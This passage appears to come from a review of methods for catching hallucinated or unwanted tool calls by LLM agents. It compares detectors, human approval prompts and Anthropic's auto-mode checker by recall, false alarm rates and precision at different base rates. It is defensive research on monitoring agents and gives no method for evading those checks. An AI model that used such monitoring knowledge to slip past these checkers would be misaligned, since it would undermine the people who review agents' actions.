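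Real reviewers also reject some correct calls. If they approve a fraction a of the correct calls, the first term in the value of asking becomes a × p. With the rates from Yan's study, asking is worthwhile when p is between 0.82 and 0.97. With those from Hossain and colleagues, the range is 0.86 to 0.96 for the short description and 0.75 to 0.97 for the prompt that states the combined effect. People took about twice as long to read that prompt, but even if the penalty for asking doubles to 0.2, the range is still 0.78 to 0.95. These figures are illustrative, because the experiments measured unwanted or unsafe actions, not hallucinated calls specifically.

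The calculation also treats each question as separate, although each prompt may make people less attentive to the next. If so, the harm of asking a question includes the errors they later overlook. A bank that asked a clerk about every transfer could end up with a reviewer near the bottom of the table. If it asked only about transfers that a detector had flagged, the clerk would see fewer prompts and find errors in a larger share of them, and both might help the clerk stay alert.

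In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculate when an agent should pause for confirmation during a long task to minimize the expected total time. Frequent checks interrupt the user, while late ones mean more work to redo after an error. In a test with 48 people, checks at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end. This approach suits work that people can redo, but a bank transfer has to be checked before the money moves.

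Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Its study does not contradict this advice, since it measured how people respond to routine prompts, not how well they review a change they know to be risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, describes some customers who divide the work this way. An engineer at the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

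## Why the reported accuracies differ and what false alarms cost

Researchers have scored these detectors on such different terms that their headline figures do not give a ranking. The table compares the main cases.

| Source | Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | Test data | Main score | False alarms | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althoubi | Syntax, installed programs, help text | The computer's shell | 2.6 ms, no model | 9,930 commands, artificial errors | 95.8% recall | 7–10% | Block or warn |
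| Ye and colleagues | Sum of token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | Berkeley benchmark | AUROC 0.76 | 27% on Simple tasks, withholding 30% of calls | Withhold |
| Ye and colleagues | Agreement among samples | Text | Ten more calls | Berkeley benchmark | AUROC 0.74 | Not reported | Withhold |
| Subramani and colleagues | Intermediate layers | Hidden states, all layers | Up to 50 times as long as writing the call | 750 synthetic requests | Utility 0.144 | Not reported | Withhold, by cost |
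| Healy and colleagues | Final layer | Hidden states, last layer | Almost none | Glaive, GPT-OSS-20B | 53% recall | 3% | Block, ask or repair (untested) |
| Noël and colleagues | Attention in every layer | Attention weights | 19 ms | Glaive, seven models | AUROC 0.87–0.96 | Not reported | None tested |
| Wu and colleagues | Gap between tool vectors | Hidden states, one layer | Under 0.1 ms | Berkeley benchmark | AUROC 0.74–0.79 | 48% at 92% recall, on one model | Switch tool (lowered accuracy) |
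| IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 | Checker's yes or no | Text | One call to a small model | 1,500 pairs of calls | Balanced accuracy 0.79 | Not reported | Left to the developer |
| Wright and colleagues | Rules and judges | Text | One or more model calls | 50 airline tasks | Success up from 47.0% to 48.5% | Not reported | Repair |
| Anthropic | Two-stage checker | User's messages and tool calls | One token, or reasoning if flagged | 10,000 real calls, 52 unwanted actions | 83% recall | 0.4% | Block, then ask a person |

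Only half of the rows have a false alarm rate, and those rates are hard to compare because they were measured on different kinds of correct calls, from volunteers' example commands to real coding sessions. The recall figures are also hard to compare, because Althoubi's 95.8% is for errors inserted on purpose, while Healy and colleagues' 53% is for mistakes a model made on its own.

### Two results for token probabilities

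The studies disagree most about token probabilities. Ye and colleagues' sum has an AUROC of 0.76, while Noël and colleagues report 0.51 to 0.62 and conclude that standard uncertainty signals can't detect hallucinated calls. Given 100 pairs of one wrong and one correct call, the score would rank about 76 pairs correctly in the first study and as few as 51 in the second.

Model size does not explain the gap. The models had 0.5 to 12 billion parameters in one study and 1 to 14 billion in the other, and both studies included Qwen 2.5 3B, on which Noël and colleagues got 0.579. Size may still matter beyond that range, since Yeats and colleagues' perplexity results rose from a mean of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters to 0.80 for models with 70 billion.

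Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Suppose Noël and colleagues tested 150 calls, of which 30 were wrong. If the true AUROC were 0.76, the standard error would be about 0.05, so a result of 0.58 would be more than three standard errors below that. They also found similarly low values on two other models.

The choice between summing and averaging could account for part of the gap between the studies, but Noël and colleagues do not state which they used. On Ye and colleagues' combined tasks, averaging instead of summing lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.71, a drop of at most about a third of the gap.

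Other ways of using the probabilities have much larger effects. Wu and colleagues compared two scores for tool choice on the Berkeley benchmark. One is the log-probability of the tool name the model wrote. The other is the margin between the two most probable names on the list, which requires the model to score every name.

| Model | Wrong calls | AUROC, name written | AUROC, margin between names |
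|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 19 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

On Gemma 3 4B, changing the formula raises the result from chance level to 0.84 on the same benchmark. The confidence intervals do not overlap, even with so few errors. A change of formula can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between the two studies. These scores ignore the tool calls' arguments, however, so they do not show that the formula caused that gap.

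The data sets also differ. Ye and colleagues used the Berkeley benchmark, and Noël and colleagues used Glaive. But the data set alone does not predict the result. Yeats and colleagues' 0.62 also came from the Berkeley benchmark. On Glaive, repeated sampling worked well for Healy and colleagues but was close to guessing for Noël and colleagues.

The last possible explanation is that the papers define a correct call differently. Ye and colleagues exclude output that the software cannot parse, while Noël and colleagues label it hallucinated. Such output averaged 3.4% in Ye and colleagues' tests but reached 17% on Gemma 3 4B. If much of it is prose, this difference probably doesn't explain the low scores, because prose tends to have lower token probabilities than calls, so an average of those probabilities would flag it.

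Mismatches with the reference answer are a more plausible cause. Noël and colleagues' software ignores capitalization and tiny numerical differences but otherwise requires the arguments to match. If a model always writes "New York, NY" where the reference has "New York", the software labels the call "hallucinated" every time, even though the call may work. The model gives the text a high probability and repeats it in every sample, so neither token probabilities nor sampling would flag it. But a trained probe could learn that calls to this tool usually get that label.

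This would explain why both untrained methods were near chance while the trained probes scored about 0.9. But it is conjecture, and Healy and colleagues' results are evidence against it, because they also compared calls with a reference but found that disagreement between samples was a reliable warning. Checking a few hundred labels by hand would test the idea. Running Qwen 2.5 3B on both data sets, with one labelling rule and both formulas, would distinguish between most of the remaining possible causes.

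Until someone does this, a developer can't assume that the 0.76 measured on one benchmark will hold for another set of tools. The finding that sampling does no better is also limited to the entropy-based methods Ye and colleagues tested. They name several other kinds of sampling score that may behave differently.

### How many flags are right

Even an undisputed score does not determine how many flags are right. That also depends on the base rate. If r is recall, f is the false alarm rate and b is the base rate, then

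precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Granite Guardian's balanced accuracy of 0.79 could come from a recall of 0.79 and a false alarm rate of 21%. If 5% of calls are wrong, a detector with those rates flags about 40 of the 50 wrong calls in every 1,000 and about 200 of the 950 correct ones, so about 17% of its flags are right. If 25% of calls are wrong, it flags about 198 of the 250 wrong calls and 158 of the 750 correct ones, so about 56% of its flags are right.

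The same formula is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged call is wrong = odds before the flag × r / f

For this detector, r / f is about 3.8. At a base rate of 5%, the odds that a call is wrong are 1 to 19 before the flag and about 1 to 5 after it. A lower false alarm rate can therefore be worth more than a higher recall. The probe on GPT-OSS-20B catches only 53% of wrong calls, but its r / f is about 18.

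The table applies the formula to four pairs of rates. The last column gives the share of tasks with at least one false alarm when each task consists of 20 correct calls.

| Detector | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision, 1% wrong | Precision, 5% wrong | Precision, 25% wrong | Tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 79% | 21% | 4% | 17% | 56% | 99% |
| StateMirror | 72% | 5.8% | 11% | 40% | 81% | 70% |
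| Probe on GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 3% | 15% | 48% | 85% | 46% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 83% | 0.4% | 68% | 92% | 99% | 8% |

Each pair of rates comes from a different set of calls, so the rows are not a ranking. Auto mode also looks for unwanted actions, only some of which are hallucinated, and its recall comes from just 52 examples.

Better agents make this problem worse. If the bank switches to a model that gets 1% of transfers wrong instead of 5%, and the first detector's rates stay the same, its precision falls from 17% to 4%. A clerk would then review about 26 correct transfers for every wrong one.

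### False alarms over a whole task

The last column shows the share of tasks interrupted at least once, which is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the false alarm rate and n is the number of correct calls in the task. At a false alarm rate of 3%, each correct call has a 97% chance of passing. The chance that 20 such calls all pass is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so 46% of tasks are interrupted. At a rate of 0.4%, about 8% are interrupted.

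Longer tasks need lower false alarm rates. With 100 correct calls per task, a rate of 3% interrupts 95% of tasks and a rate of 0.4% interrupts 33%. To interrupt no more than 5% of 20-call tasks, a detector would need a rate of about 0.26%.

These figures assume that false alarms are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of another, but they may cluster. Althoubi's 198 false alarms involved only 95 of 482 programs, so an agent that keeps using one of those programs might trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, while another agent triggers none. A 3% rate produces an average of 0.6 false alarms per task, but the share of tasks interrupted could range from 3%, if the false alarms all fall in the same tasks, to 60%, if no task has more than one.

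Misses accumulate in the same way. If 5% of calls are wrong and errors are independent, 64% of 20-call tasks contain at least one wrong call. If the agent repaired every wrong call the detector flagged, a recall of 0.79 would reduce that to 19%, and a recall of 0.53 would reduce it to 38%. To get the lower figure, the bank would have to accept interruptions to more correct tasks.

### What one false alarm costs

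The effect of a false alarm depends on how the system responds to it. A warning still lets the correct call run. In auto mode, a block usually leads to one extra attempt, according to Anthropic. Asking a person takes time and may make that person less attentive to later prompts.

Repair has a different risk, because the agent may replace a correct call with a wrong one. At a base rate of 5%, the first detector flags five correct calls for every wrong one, so repair helps only if the rate at which the agent fixes flagged wrong calls is at least five times the rate at which it spoils flagged correct ones. If it fixes 90% of the wrong calls, it can spoil at most about 18% of the correct ones. At a base rate of 25%, an agent with the same 90% repair rate would fix more calls than it spoiled even if it spoiled every correct call that the detector flagged.

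Accuracy fell on every model when Wu and colleagues switched flagged calls to the tool with the nearest vector, whether they replaced 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the Berkeley calls. Even an informative warning can be a poor basis for choosing the replacement tool.

False alarms can also rule out a checker that misses fewer dangerous actions. Anthropic tried a version of auto mode's checker that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it could not recognise permission, so it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic therefore chose a version that missed more dangerous actions.

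### Errors that carry over

Most scores in the comparison table come from single calls. In a longer task, an early error can make later calls look safer than they are. Suppose the bank's model calls `find_payee` for the wrong Maria. The lookup succeeds, and the model copies the account number into `transfer_funds` with a probability close to 1 for every digit. Ten samples would contain the same number, and a checker model would find it in the conversation, even though the transfer would go to the wrong person.

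Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, describes this effect and suggests a correction that carries confidence forward from one step to the next:

cₜ = δ × rawₜ + (1 − δ) × cₜ₋₁ × γ

Here cₜ is the confidence at step t, rawₜ is the confidence computed from that step's token probabilities, and δ sets the weight of the current step. The factor γ measures how well the model predicted the last tool result. It is in effect the probability the model assigned to the kind of result that occurred, such as a success or an error message.

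With δ at 0.4, a raw confidence of 0.95 and a previous confidence of 0.90, a fully expected result gives a new confidence of 0.38 + 0.54 = 0.92. If the model had given that kind of result a probability of only 0.1, the new confidence would be 0.43. This could catch an agent that carries on after a failed lookup. It would not catch the wrong Maria, because the model expected the lookup to succeed and it did. Mao has not yet tested the method on tool-using agents.

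*TRACER* (2026) uses evidence from the agent's behaviour as well as token probabilities, which can stay high while an agent repeats itself or misuses tools. At each step it scores four warning signs: improbable text, repetition, a mismatch between an action and its result, and poor coordination between the agent and the user. It weights the scores and takes the largest as the risk for that step. Using the maximum prevents three normal scores from hiding one severe problem, as they could in an average, but it also means that a false alarm in any one sign becomes a false alarm for the step.

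A warning's timing matters as much as its accuracy. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied uncertainty in open models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, far larger than those in most other experiments, and concluded that early uncertainty cannot predict failure in long tasks. Yet *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a confidence score at the final step as "diagnostically too late". A late warning would still be useful if a bank transfer were the last step of the task, but not if the agent had already moved the money at step 3 of 20.

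*Last Step Matters* measures whether the agent's final answer was correct, not whether each call was. These can differ because an agent can recover from a wrong call or fail a task even when every call was reasonable. A score that fails to predict the outcome might therefore still catch individual errors, but testing this requires a label for each call.

### Closed models

*Last Step Matters* left out closed models because their token probabilities are unavailable. The studies of probes and attention detectors also left them out, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest closed models. Ye and colleagues point out that scores based only on sampled text can be used with closed models, but they did not test this.

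The best evidence on methods that need only text comes from Bouchard and Chauhan, who tested five models, including the closed GPT-4o mini. Token-probability scores were erratic in their multi-turn tests, but two other methods did better. Asking the model to assess its own run was the strongest inexpensive method in most settings. Running the task several times and comparing the runs was often the strongest overall, especially when the comparison checked whether the runs took the same set of actions.

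Both approaches would work with a closed model, but Bouchard and Chauhan applied them to whole conversations. The bank would need a simulated copy of its systems to compare full runs before making a transfer. It could ask the model to assess itself just before the transfer, but in the closest single-turn test, where Ye and colleagues had models judge their own calls, the AUROC was only 0.68.

### New tools

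Detectors trained on one set of tools tend to lose much of their accuracy on another, as happened with MICE, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector, and Yeats and colleagues' probes.

Noël and colleagues tested a method that needs no labelled calls. It uses a small pool of unlabelled calls to set a threshold on the Fiedler value in each layer, then flags a call by a majority vote of the layers. Its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.81 across their seven models, below that of their trained detectors but well above that of token probabilities. They did not test the thresholds on different tools, so a developer would still need a fresh pool of calls for each new set of tools.

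Rules have an advantage here because they don't need examples of errors. Althoubi's verifier reads a new program's help text the first time an agent uses it, and a schema check works as soon as the developer has defined the tool.

### Correct calls that differ from the reference

Comparing calls with a reference answer can also undercount false alarms. If a correct call is labeled "hallucinated" because it differs harmlessly from the reference, flagging it counts as a successful detection, even though in practice the detector has interrupted a call that should have run.

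Suppose 240 of 1,000 calls are labeled "hallucinated", but 40 of them would have worked. A detector with the rates of the GPT-OSS-20B probe flags 53% of the 240, or 127 calls, and 3% of the other 760, or 23 calls. Its precision according to the labels is 85%. If it flags the 40 harmless calls at the same rate as the rest of the 240, 21 of the 127 are false alarms. The true precision is then 71%, and the false alarm rate is 5.5% instead of 3%. In tasks with 20 correct calls each, false alarms would interrupt 68% of tasks instead of 46%.

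Healy and colleagues do not estimate how many harmless variations they mislabelled. A bank could do so by having staff review a random sample of the calls labelled wrong. It should also check a sample of those labelled correct, since a reference answer can contain a mistake.
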